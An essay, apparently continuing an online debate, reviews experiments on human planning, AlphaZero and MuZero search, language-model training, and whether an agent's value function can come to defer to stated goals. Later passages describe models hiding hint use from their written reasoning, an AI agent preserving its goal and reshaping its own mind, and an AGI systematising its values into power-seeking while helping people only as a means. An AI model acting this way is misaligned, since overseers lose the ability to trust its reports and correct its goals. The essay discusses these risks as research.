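In *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) had 17 adults play 201 rounds of a game now known as the two-step task. In each round, a player chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to one of two coloured screens 70 percent of the time and to the other screen 30 percent of the time. The player then picked one of two options on that screen and either won money or got nothing. The four options' chances of winning drifted slowly between 25 and 75 percent, so players had to keep learning.

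The informative rounds are those with an unusual transition. Suppose the left symbol usually leads to the pink screen, but this time it leads to the blue one, and the player wins. A player who repeats whatever has just worked will choose left again. Psychologists call this *model-free* choice, because it requires no knowledge of which symbol usually leads to which screen. A *model-based* player, who uses that knowledge, should switch to the right symbol, which usually leads to blue. For example, suppose the player valued both screens at 0.5 before the win and values blue at 0.6 after it. The left symbol is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and the right symbol is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57.

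People used both model-free and model-based values. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, but this effect depended on whether the transition had been a common one, as expected if they were looking ahead. The best-fitting formula was a weighted sum of the two values, with a median weight of 61 percent on the model-free value and 39 percent on the model-based one.

The task separates people who look ahead from people who don't, but both need to learn from their winnings how good the options on each screen are. The model-based player, who looks ahead, also multiplies those learned values by the probability of reaching each screen. Byrnes's agent can do that too, because its world model predicts where a choice will lead. So the 39 percent is not the share of choices that people make by expected utility in Towards_Keeperhood's sense.

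The figure also depends on the game. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original version gave players little incentive to plan, so they may have planned less than they could. Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, suggest another reading, in which a goal-directed process chooses between single actions and habitual sequences. On this reading, a player who seems to be repeating a lucky choice may be carrying out a routine she chose on purpose.

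Daw and his colleagues also scanned the players' brains. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers associate with reward prediction errors, reflected both model-based and model-free values, though they had expected it to reflect only model-free learning. The model-based signal was stronger in players whose choices relied more on planning. They suggest that predictions from a world model might help train the habit system, which could then store the results of planning and use them later without planning again. If so, a step could acquire value because someone had worked out that it was a good one. This is only a hypothesis, and the scanner measured blood oxygen, which is affected by several things besides dopamine.

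### Where people stop looking

People can examine every possible sequence in a small two-step plan, but a plan with eight steps and two choices at each step has 256 possible sequences, so they have to leave most of them out. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) studied which sequences people leave out.

In the study, 46 volunteers used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen, making two to eight moves. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the volunteers aimed for the highest total. Some moves carried a large loss of 140 in one group, 100 in another and 70 in the third. A gain of 140 could follow such a loss. In the group that lost 140, players could always do equally well by avoiding the large loss, but in the other two groups the best sequence often included it.

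Players often accepted a loss of 70 to reach the larger gain when few moves remained, but tended to avoid the loss and miss the gain when the same choice came deeper in a longer plan. The researchers tested several explanations by fitting formulas to the choices. A formula that assumed people examined every sequence to the end predicted 77 percent of the choices. The best formula, which assumed people were especially likely to stop examining a sequence once they reached a large loss, predicted 91 percent. In 40 of the 46 players, this tendency was stronger than the general tendency to stop early.

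Ordinary dislike of losses didn't explain the result. Players treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as gains of the same size, but the researchers still had to include early stopping in the formula after allowing for this. Players also didn't stop less often in the groups where stopping lost them more. Huys and colleagues therefore describe early stopping as a reflex that interferes with planning.

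This is some of the best experimental support for Byrnes's cycle, in which a thought with negative valence gives way to another thought. It is also evidence that the cycle can make people plan badly. Someone who added up the whole sequence would continue past the loss of 70 because the gain of 140 outweighs it. If the breeder's most promising plan begins with cutting down ten years of infected trees, she may drop it before she has thought about what to plant in their place. Writing the plan down could help her, since the later steps would still be on the page after the first one had put her off.

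Players also sometimes went to a box because of its past rewards. One box usually led to the large gain, but only if the player had another move left. With a single move remaining, players still went there about 40 percent of the time, even though this lost them 20 and the alternative would have earned them 20. The box had apparently acquired value by leading to the large gain, and it kept that value even when players could no longer reach the gain.

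### A few steps and then a stored value

Someone who plans only a few steps ahead needs some estimate of the value of what comes after. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) propose that people predict those few steps and then use a value stored from past experience. They call this "plan-until-habit". It matches the formula from Byrnes's exchange with Demski, in which the agent adds the rewards it predicts along the way to the learned value of the point where it stops.

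One experiment tested this by adding a third step to the two-step task. Players made two choices, each of which usually led to one place and sometimes to another, and ended in one of four final states. Only one state held a reward, which moved after about five rounds on average. After a win, a player's first choice in the next round depends on how far ahead she looks.

| The winning round's two transitions | Plans to the end | Plans one step, then uses a stored value | Acts from habit alone |
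|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeats | Repeats | Repeats |
| Common, rare | Switches | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare, common | Switches | Switches | Repeats |
| Rare, rare | Repeats | Switches | Repeats |

The difference is clearest in the last row. Someone planning to the end aims for the final state that held the reward, so she repeats her first choice, which is the best way to get back there. Someone planning one step aims for the middle state she passed through on the way, so she changes her first choice to reach it more reliably.

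Fifteen players had two seconds for each response and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and plan-until-habit explained first choices best, without adding pure habit. The hurried players relied more on the stored value. But a direct comparison of choices after a loss showed no difference in plan-until-habit between the groups, so the evidence that hurried players used it more comes mainly from choices after wins and from the fitted formulas.

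Huys and his colleagues had tried adding stored values in this way, and it hadn't improved their account. The tasks may explain the difference. Every move in the game Huys and his colleagues used had its own gain or loss, so a player who stopped planning early still had gains and losses to add up. Keramati and colleagues point out that in the three-step game, a player who looked one step ahead and stored nothing would have had no reason to prefer either symbol. The breeder's work is more like the three-step game, because none of her early steps restores any forest.

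In these experiments, the stored value came from past wins over hundreds of rounds with the same few symbols, not from a calculation like Towards_Keeperhood's. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (2015) suggests another division, in which an agent selects its goals by habit and then plans how to reach them. Such a person could be flexible about methods and still keep returning to a goal mainly because it had brought rewards before. But Keramati and his colleagues argue that this model can't explain their players' choices, because it predicts that people will repeat their first choice after any win.

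### What practice improves

Laboratory games with only two or three steps limit how far ahead anyone can plan. *Distinct developmental trajectories in the cognitive components of complex planning* criticizes the two-step task for this, and adds that real plans often have far too many branches to examine them all. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a harder game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board and try to get four in a row.

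The researchers explained people's moves with a program that both scores positions and searches ahead. It scores a position by counting features, such as three pieces in a line with an empty square beside them, and adding up their weights, much as Byrnes's value function adds up concepts. It then improves this score by looking at possible replies, concentrating on the most promising lines of play and dropping those with low scores. It also overlooks some features at random, as people do. Because the program has separate settings for search depth, oversights and scoring quality, the researchers could estimate which of these changed as a player improved.

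Thirty people played five sessions against computer opponents, and their ratings rose by an average of 90 Elo points. On this chess rating scale, a player rated 90 points above an opponent can expect to score about 63 percent of the available points. The researchers attributed 36 points of the gain to deeper search and 46 to fewer oversights, while slightly worse scoring of positions lowered ratings by about 7. Their analysis leaves about 15 points of the improvement unexplained.

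In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they searched more deeply but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more features. The estimated depth of four to six moves may overstate how far ahead people consciously plan, since the program works out later moves only loosely.

Among 1,000 people who played on their phones, search also deepened over the first 100 games, but their scoring improved too. It had started out worse than the laboratory players' scoring, so scoring may improve mostly when people begin with a poor idea of what matters. The researchers think learning to score better could be important in chess or Go, where many useful features aren't obvious. Players who improved also got better at remembering the features that matter in this game, which may let them judge positions faster and so search more of them. *Searching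 for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate over whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly search, and these results suggest that recognition helps people search.

The breeder can't practice a hundred times first. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, studied people in a situation more like hers. They invented or adapted 121 board games, nearly all new to the participants, and had 238 people read the rules and, without playing, judge who would win.

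The program that best matched these judgements simulated about six quick games between two players who looked only one move ahead. It accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average answers, nearly as much as the noise in those answers allowed. A version that searched about five moves deep and scored positions in a more sophisticated way accounted for 65 percent. People facing a new problem seem to look much less far ahead than an expert would.

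The better program gives a move a high score if it brings a player closer to winning or blocks the opponent, which anyone who understands the rules can judge without having played. These scores differ from both stored habits and expected utilities. So a useful score for a new situation can come from knowing what the goal is. This weakens the argument that an agent has to fall back on old rewards when it lacks experience, and it fits Towards_Keeperhood's view that the world model can evaluate unfamiliar steps. But Collins and colleagues told people what counted as winning, so their results don't explain why anyone would want to win. Progress toward a goal is also much easier to see on a board than in a field of seedlings.

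Wei Ji Ma, the senior researcher on the four-in-a-row study, said in Medical Xpress (2023) that planning in the laboratory still has to be connected with planning in real life. These games all last minutes, and someone else has already chosen the player's goal.

### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero, which Byrnes uses as an example of an agent with a learned value function, combines search with learned scores. David Silver and colleagues describe the method in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, which indicates how promising the move looks, and a value between −1 and +1, which estimates the result of the game.

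To choose a move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. Starting from the current position, it repeatedly follows the move with the highest sum of two terms:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and n is how many times the search has tried it. N counts the tries of all the moves from that position, and c controls how much the program explores. When the search reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, it takes the network's value for that position instead of playing on to checkmate. It then uses this value to update the average for every move along the path, reversing the sign for the opponent's turns. After many repetitions, 800 per move during training, the program usually plays the move it has tried most.

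Suppose move A has a probability of 0.6, and the search has tried it nine times with an average value of 0.1. Move B has a probability of 0.2, and the search has never tried it, so its Q is still at the starting value of 0. If c is 1.5, A's total is 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37 and B's is 0.9, so the program tries B. If the network then gives the resulting position a value of −0.5, B's total falls to about −0.03, and the program returns to A. But B's second term keeps growing as N rises. If A's average stays at 0.1, the program will try B again once the two moves have been tried 27 times in total. The players in Huys's experiment had no such rule, and when they met a large loss they often didn't consider the moves that came after it.

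Search also trains the network. After each game that AlphaZero plays against itself, training adjusts the network's move probabilities toward the share of the search's tries that each move received, and its value estimates toward the game's final result. The network gradually learns to immediately suggest moves that it previously needed a search to find, which improves later searches.

AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version for Go, shows how much search adds. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) reports an Elo rating of 5,185 for the program with search and 3,055 when it simply played the move to which its network assigned the highest probability. The network alone was a strong player, but a gap of more than 2,000 points means that it would almost never beat the version that searched.

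Accurate evaluation also reduces the amount of search needed. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program at the time. AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match, because its better evaluation of positions made up for examining a thousandth as many.

### MuZero and a model learned for the purpose

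AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules of the game, so its predictions of what a move would do were always right. The breeder has no such rules, and neither does MuZero, which has to learn its predictions as well as its values (Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*, 2020).

MuZero's search uses three learned functions. One turns recent observations, such as frames from a video game, into an internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. A third takes an internal state and produces move probabilities and a value, as in AlphaZero. The program can simulate several actions in a row without predicting what the screen will look like. It adds up the predicted rewards along the way and uses the learned value where the search stops, as in plan-until-habit.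 It equalled AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and did better than earlier programs across 57 Atari games.

This design blurs Byrnes's division between facts and wants. Training adjusts MuZero's internal states only to support accurate predictions of rewards, values and moves, so the model may leave out anything that doesn't affect these. If a breeder's mind worked this way, her picture of the orchard would already reflect what had mattered to her in the past.

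MuZero also had far more experience than any person planning a career could have. In training it completed an enormous number of scored games, and the values it assigns where its search stops are reliable because similar positions have led to known results many times. MuZero is therefore good evidence that a learned value can stand in for a long future, but only when the agent has been through similar futures repeatedly.

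In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2021), Jessica Hamrick and colleagues varied when and how deeply MuZero searched. They tested it on tasks including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and a small version of Go. Search helped most during training, because it gave the network better moves and experience to learn from. Shallow search did as well as more complicated search except in the tasks that needed the most reasoning. Search alone wasn't enough to make the program cope well with new situations.

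This last result qualifies Towards_Keeperhood's argument that the world model generalises further than the value function. That may be true in people, but when an agent's model is wrong about a new situation, looking further ahead makes its plans depend on more of the model's errors.

### Strong chess without search

Anian Ruoss and colleagues removed the search altogether. For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), they took positions from 10 million human games and used Stockfish to estimate how good each legal move was. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters to reproduce those estimates. To play, the network scored every legal move and the program played the one with the highest score, without examining any reply. In fast games on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only about 2,300 against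 other programs.

The scores came from Stockfish, which had searched to produce them, so this result doesn't show that scoring positions works better than looking ahead. The network compressed the results of billions of small searches into a single judgement. An experienced breeder might similarly recognise a good cross at a glance because she, or the people who taught her, once worked out many similar cases, but nobody has done the same for restoring a forest.

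Later work suggests that such networks sometimes do look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues examined the network from Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions with a single clearly best line of play, they could use the network's internal activity to predict its best move two turns ahead with 92 percent accuracy. Changing the activity at the squares involved in that future move had an unusually large effect on what the network played.

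In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues found something similar in an agent that had learned Sokoban from reward, without being given a world model or a search procedure. Its internal activity contained plans for where to push the boxes, and the agent changed its behaviour when the researchers changed those plans. A learning process that rewards good results can therefore produce planning inside a component that nobody designed to plan. This makes Towards_Keeperhood's worry about an optimizer inside the thought generator a little less far-fetched, though the agent was planning to solve the puzzle it had been rewarded for solving, and nothing suggests that it had other goals.

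Explicit search still helps when a model has learned to evaluate positions. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), John Schultz and colleagues trained a language model to predict moves, positions and values in board games. Adding a search guided by those predictions made it a considerably stronger player.

### Language models have no separate critic

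Current language models don't fit the actor-critic picture very well. A model produces text one token at a time, and usually no separate component scores its plans while the model is running. But it may still write out several approaches to a problem, consider which is most likely to work, abandon one halfway through and start again.

Some training methods do use a critic and then discard it. Others never have one. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a critic-free method for the model it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a program checks which are right. Each answer then gets a score relative to its group:

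Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every part of the right answer more likely, including any false starts, and every part of the wrong answers less likely. With this kind of training, an early version of the model went from solving about 16 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition to about 71 percent, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches.

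The company's researchers also tried a search like AlphaZero's and reported that it didn't work well. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position does, and they found it hard to train a value model good enough to guide the search. So the reasoning improved without the value model that Byrnes considers central, at least as a separate component.

A model that writes "the second approach is more likely to succeed" is making an explicit judgement about a plan, which appears to support Towards_Keeperhood, though what a model writes may differ from what determines its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. People's accounts of their own motives have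 the same weakness, which was part of Byrnes's reply to Towards_Keeperhood.

The model may also contain something like a value function. For *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Can Demircan and colleagues gave the open model Llama 3 70B written records of simple reward tasks, including a version of the two-step task. Llama had learned only to predict text, but its internal activity included signals that closely matched the prediction errors of temporal-difference learning. When the researchers interfered with those signals, Llama's value estimates got worse.

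Another signal seems to track whether a line of reasoning is succeeding. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Anqi Zhang and colleagues trained a small program to predict from a model's internal activity whether each provisional answer was correct. Using these predictions to stop the model early cut its text by about 24 percent without making it less accurate. The model had often kept checking after its activity already indicated that the answer was right, so it wasn't making full use of this information.

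Neither signal is valence in Byrnes's sense. A signal that an outside program can read may have little influence on what the model does, and an estimate that an answer is correct is closer to a belief than to a desire. The experiments show that training on text and rewards can produce evaluation without a separate critic, so the world model and value function are harder to separate in these systems than in diagrams that show them as distinct components.

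### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for values in models' choices instead of their internal activity. They had models choose between two described outcomes, such as receiving some money or saving some lives, then looked for a set of utilities that would account for all the choices. Such utilities fit larger models' choices better, and those choices were less often circular, as when A is chosen over B, B over C, and C over A. In larger models, the utility of a gamble also tended to be close to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes, as it would be for an expected-utility maximiser.

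Some results were less reassuring. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to value lives in some countries several times as much as lives in others. Its choices between money now and money later fitted hyperbolic discounting, which can make an agent reverse its decisions as a reward gets closer.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise this kind of test in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' stated preferences can change with irrelevant details of the format. A model forced to choose between two lives will state a preference, but it may show little or none if it can also answer that they are equally valuable. Mazeika and his colleagues found that their results held under several changes of wording, so the consistency is probably not just due to phrasing. Forced choices can still make a weak tendency look like a firm value.

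Even perfectly consistent answers would not settle the dispute, because a model could produce them by calculating expected utility, by something like valence, or by having learned from human writing what a sensible person would say. The preferences a model states in a questionnaire may also have little to do with what it pursues over a long task.

### Sutskever on emotions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that emotions might act as a kind of value function. He described a man who had lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever took this as a sign that emotions help make people capable agents. The story is much like Damasio's account of Elliot.

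Sutskever said that current models lack a good value function. In training, a model may reason for a thousand steps before its answer is scored, and it learns nothing until then. With a good value function, it could notice partway through that an approach was hopeless and learn at once not to choose it next time. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't have to wait for checkmate to know that something has gone wrong. Sutskever expected value functions to become more important in AI, but he thought an AI could learn the same things without one, only more slowly.

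His comparison supports Byrnes's view of what a learned value is for, and the lesion studies had already suggested that people choose badly without it. But it was a remark in an interview, without new evidence, and the benefit he described is faster learning. In mathematics or programming, a value function can learn to identify hopeless approaches early from thousands of finished attempts, but the breeder's project gives her almost nothing to learn from.

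### Long tasks that someone can check

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, then found the task length at which a model succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was around 50 minutes. Newer models can complete tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

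Systems without a separate critic can therefore pursue a goal through a long task, which is evidence that long tasks don't always require one. But task length here means how long the work takes a human, and a model may finish much faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and a result that someone can check, for example by running the finished program. The model doesn't have to decide that the task is worth doing, or keep working on it for years as the people who assigned it lose interest.

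Training also depends on being able to check results. DeepSeek could reward its model for right answers because a program could recognise them within moments, and AlphaZero could learn from checkmates. Nobody can train an agent the same way to restore a forest, because that would mean running ten thousand thirty-year breeding programmes and rewarding the successful ones. For a goal like that, both a learned value and a written estimate of success would have to rest on experience of other things, and no experiment has yet compared how well the two work.

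## Whether the value function can come to defer to a stated goal, and what follows for AI alignment

If an agent's explicit estimates usually turn out better than its felt ones, it might learn to rely on the explicit ones. Its value function would then defer to the world model by copying the model's estimate of how good a plan is. In the 2025 thread, Towards_Keeperhood described how this could happen, but later conceded that people probably don't keep themselves working this way. He was thinking mainly of AI agents that start out with no picture of themselves, so his concession about people leaves the question open for those agents.

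### How an agent could learn to follow its own estimates

Suppose an AI agent runs a chestnut nursery and gets reward when seedlings survive. At first it follows whatever plan scores well, such as watering the plants that look dry. Then its thought generator happens to produce the question "What are my goals here?" and the answer "to have as many healthy seedlings as possible by spring". With this answer in mind, the agent thinks of improving the drainage, a plan that scores better than the ones it found without asking. Temporal-difference learning raises the valence of asking the question, so the agent asks it more often. The answer is only a belief, a guess about what would bring high reward.

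Later the agent thinks of checking whether its plans would achieve the stated goal. The value function rates heavy watering highly because watering has often come before reward, but the world model predicts that this much water will rot the roots by March. The agent drops the plan and does better as a result, so checking gains valence too.

The last step comes when the felt score and the check repeatedly differ and the check is usually right. Towards_Keeperhood thought the value function would then shift toward the check's result, because that result better predicts the valence the plan will have later.

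A made-up calculation shows how this shift could occur. Let f be the score a plan gets from the value function's ordinary weights, e the world model's estimate, and d the degree of deferral, from 0 to 1:

valence = (1 − d)f + de

Suppose d is 0.1, f is 2 and e is 8, so the valence is 2.6. The plan turns out to be worth 7, an error of 4.4. A simple learning rule changes d in proportion to this error and to the gap between e and f:

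new d = 0.1 + 0.01 × 4.4 × 6 ≈ 0.36

If similar plans keep turning out the same way, d settles at about 0.83, where the valence is 7. By then the value function mostly passes on the world model's estimate, and the agent pursues a goal stored as a belief.

A new belief can now change the agent's behaviour without any new reward. If the agent concludes that studying statistics would help it reach its goal, it studies statistics. Towards_Keeperhood suggested that the agent could also come to believe that it is more likely to achieve its goal if it preserves that goal, or that it could use an understanding of its own mind to reshape that mind into a better optimizer. He thought the reshaping would work only for an agent at least as intelligent as the cleverest people.

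He didn't expect the stored goal to clash badly with the value function in situations where the value function can judge plans. But many goals fit those situations equally well. In the nursery, "healthy seedlings", "seedlings that the inspector will count as healthy" and "as much land under chestnut as possible" could all have led to the same drainage work. People may extend their values in similar ways because their brains are alike, but an AI with a different design could extend the same values differently.

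### Learning without foresight

Byrnes objects that temporal-difference learning has no foresight. This objection is strong against the version in which the value function learns to follow stored estimates for the sake of success in very long tasks. It is weaker against the nursery version, where every step brings a reward within a season and the rule only has to correct errors as they occur.

But a short payoff also limits what the agent learns. It has found that its estimates are reliable for seedlings it can count in spring. No reward has trained it on estimates about a forest a century from now, so whether it gives them the same weight depends on how the value function generalises. The deferral account relies on this generalisation, because agents that defer only to estimates about next spring wouldn't achieve anything very far-reaching by deferring.

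### Shirts with an odd number of buttons

Byrnes accepted a weak form of deferral. A person's world model could contain the concept "I will have high expected utility", and this concept could acquire high valence. The person would then tend to do what they believed would bring high utility, other things being equal and while they were thinking about it. But Byrnes denied that what counts as utility could become independent of primary rewards.

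His example was the share of shirts with an odd number of buttons. Even if he defined "my utility" as this share, and his world model could estimate how any plan would affect it, he still wouldn't want to sew on a button.

The example shows that defining something as a goal isn't enough to make it motivating, but Towards_Keeperhood hadn't proposed that it was. He expected an agent's stated goals to stay close to self-reflective thoughts that already have high valence, and he called drifting away from them a possible but unlikely failure. An agent is more likely to reach an odd goal through a series of revisions that each seem reasonable. The breeder might decide that her life's work is really to preserve chestnut genes, then that the number of living trees is the best measure of this, then that she could keep the most trees alive as potted seedlings in a warehouse. The thought "my life's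 work" has strong valence for her throughout, and some of that valence carries over to whatever she currently believes her life's work to be.

In Byrnes's sum, the warehouse would also add its own weight. She has never enjoyed warehouses, and her friends would find the plan strange, so she would probably stop and wonder where her reasoning had gone wrong. An agent that gave nearly all its weight to the stated goal would build the warehouse. The shirt example therefore shows that a goal needs some connection to valence, but it doesn't show how long and indirect that connection can be.

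### The Keeper and the jazz listener

Towards_Keeperhood then described an extreme case, based on the Keepers in Yudkowsky's fictional world of dath ilan, who undergo intensive training in rationality. The imagined Keeper has good rules of thumb for estimating the expected utility of each action, and even of each thought he might think next, and he reasons this way all the time. Towards_Keeperhood felt that describing him as an ordinary actor-critic agent missed what made him effective, and suspected that an AI would have to go a good way towards reasoning like him before it could decisively change the world.

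Byrnes saw no problem with the ordinary description. If the Keeper uses a rule of thumb, then using it has positive valence for him, which comes from past rewards.

Towards_Keeperhood replied that the Keeper might have received the rewards during training, for thinking productively. Productive thinking would then have valence whatever it was about, and he could apply it to almost any goal. If his motivation began to fail, he could think strategically about how to restore it.

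Byrnes thought this treated learning as something that ends when training does. In his account, the value function keeps changing throughout the agent's life, and when it predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, it becomes less likely to predict that reward again. He described a depressed woman who has always liked jazz. She puts on a record, doesn't enjoy it and turns it off, and she learns that there is no point in putting on jazz, at least in her present mood. Productive thinking would lose its appeal in the same way if it stopped bringing rewards.

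The made-up calculation behaves like this too. If d has reached 0.83 and a plan with the same scores turns out to be worth only 2, the error is −5 and one update lowers d back to about 0.53.

Towards_Keeperhood agreed and gave up the hypothesis that trained enjoyment of productive thinking would keep supplying valence for any goal. He still held that world-model estimates determine which plans succeed.

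Byrnes's own explanation of the Keeper partly supports the possibility of deferral. If the trainee looked up to his teacher, and the teacher said that estimating expected utility is good, the trainee may go on believing this long after he graduates, because imagining himself as someone the teacher would admire is a primary reward each time. Byrnes added that this kind of reward can support many motivations, since cultural norms are somewhat arbitrary. A community that admires people for following their estimates wherever they lead could therefore sustain a good deal of deferral. The reward would come without delay, and the goals could vary from member to member.

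The jazz argument also assumes that the agent keeps learning. Byrnes expects this of the brain-like AGI he studies, but developers generally release today's language models with fixed weights. If such a model came to follow its stated goals during training, disappointing results after release wouldn't weaken that tendency, at least until the developers trained it again.

### Knowing that a drug would be rewarding

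Towards_Keeperhood's heroin example doesn't test whether the value function can come to defer to a stated goal. His critic didn't start to value heroin when his world model predicted that it would be rewarding. In the nursery, the value function comes to follow a different prediction, an estimate of how well a plan serves the agent's stated goal. Towards_Keeperhood's goals include reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and heroin addiction would interfere with that, so he wouldn't want heroin even if his critic deferred completely to his stated goals.

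A better test would be an action that would serve a person's goals but has never rewarded her. Byrnes endorses the blogger Scott Alexander's observation that thinking about studying Swahili is rewarding, because it goes with a flattering picture of oneself, but sitting down to study is not. The natural result is that a person sincerely intends to learn Swahili but doesn't. She believes that studying would serve her goal, but her value function doesn't defer to that belief when it is time to study. Such failures are so common that deferral in people must usually be weak, though people who study for years without enjoying it are not especially rare.

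### Lewis on desire as belief

The philosopher David Lewis argued against a related idea, that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. He gave a mathematical argument, in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and more simply in *Desire as Belief II* (1996), that this match can't survive ordinary changes of belief.

G is the proposition that it would be good for the breeder to switch to gene insertion. Belief and desire both range from 0 to 1. She gives G a probability of 0.6, so on this view her desire to switch is also 0.6. She gives a probability of 0.5 to her switching.

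Lewis used the kind of decision theory Jeffrey developed, in which the desirability of switching depends only on how things would be if she switched. Learning that she will switch therefore can't change how desirable switching is. If the strength of her desire to switch always equals her degree of belief in G, then learning that she will switch can't change her belief in G either, so her switching and G must be statistically independent.

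Now a friend who knows all the facts tells her that at least one of these is true: she will switch, or switching would be good. This excludes only the case where both are false, which had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Her belief in G rises:

P(G) = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75

Her desire to switch stays at 0.6, because the friend's remark rules out none of the possibilities in which she switches. Her belief and desire no longer match, even though she has only learned something and reasoned correctly about it.

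Huw Price replied in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989) that Lewis had picked the wrong belief. Her desire to switch should equal the probability that switching would be good, given that she switches. Before the friend speaks, this is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Afterwards, both probabilities have grown by the same factor, so their ratio is still 0.6 and still matches her desire.

An expected-utility estimate is already conditional in Price's sense, since it weights each outcome by its probability given the plan. Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out a value function that copies such an estimate, though it would be a problem for one that copied an unconditional belief such as "gene insertion is the good choice". The argument concerns ideally consistent agents, whereas Byrnes's value function can score the gym differently depending on whether someone thinks of its smell. The argument also can't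 show whether a desire matches a belief because the value function copies the belief or because wishful thinking has shaped the belief, since the equations are the same in both cases.

### How a stated goal grows

The nursery agent's answer to "What are my goals here?" may change as the agent learns more. *Value systematization*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, describes one way this could happen. Ngo defines value systematization as learning to represent one's earlier values as special cases of simpler values with a broader scope. He compares it to physicists' discovery that Newton's mechanics is a special case of general relativity. His clearest human example is utilitarianism. Utilitarians begin with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and end up caring mainly about total welfare, which covers many of those intuitions and gives definite answers where the intuitions were vague.

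Ngo thinks simplicity favours replacing many values with one, while what he calls conservatism favours keeping the values and goals the agent already has. People differ in how they balance the two, and they rarely systematise outside morality. For example, hardly anyone looks for a single principle behind their taste in food. Ngo thinks AIs may systematise less than people do, partly because artificial networks can be larger than brains and so are under less pressure to simplify.

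He still considers this the most plausible way for an AGI to acquire large-scale goals that its designers didn't want. Early in training, it might value obedience, human morality, curiosity and access to more tools. It would mostly behave well, because anything extreme would conflict with several of these values. Later it might come to see curiosity and tool use as instances of gaining power over the world. Its everyday behaviour might hardly change, but it would now help people as a means to power. Systematisation can also go well, for example if an AI combines morality and cooperation toward other AIs into a general benevolence.

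Ngo's process doesn't require deferral, because training could simplify an AI's values by changing the network directly, without the AI thinking about them. But he also describes an AI that reasons about how to trade off its goals in a new situation, after which training builds its conclusions into the network. That is close to the nursery agent, whose stated goal comes to govern its choices because planning with it has worked.

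Values can also become more specific, which Ngo calls value concretisation. For example, an agent that values resources in general might come to value only money if money is the only resource it meets during training. He thinks this could sometimes protect people, because a hidden goal that seldom affects what an AI does takes up room in the network for no benefit, and further training might remove it.

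Thane Ruthenis, another writer on AI alignment, described a mind that has to infer what it was optimised to do and then does it. Training has given it many rules of thumb, none of which captures what the training was for, though their weighted sum comes close. Because the inference is imperfect, the goal it arrives at would still differ from the real one.

Ruthenis came to think this story plausible but unnecessarily complicated, and explained Ngo's examples by the way agents think at different scales. An agent that cares about Alice and Bob may plan at the level of nations, where individual people don't appear, so it translates its concern into terms it can use there, such as the health of the economy. For Ruthenis, the translated goal is only a means of serving the agent's love for Alice and Bob, and the agent would stop promoting economic growth if growth began to harm them. An agent that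 had systematised its values in Ngo's sense might carry on, because Alice and Bob would by then be two examples of what it cares about.

Deferral could produce either agent. If the value function still responds when the world model predicts that Alice will suffer, the translated goal remains a means of serving the original concern. If it responds only to the judgment "good for the economy", the original concern no longer has any influence, even if the agent remembers having it.

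### The part that drives decisions

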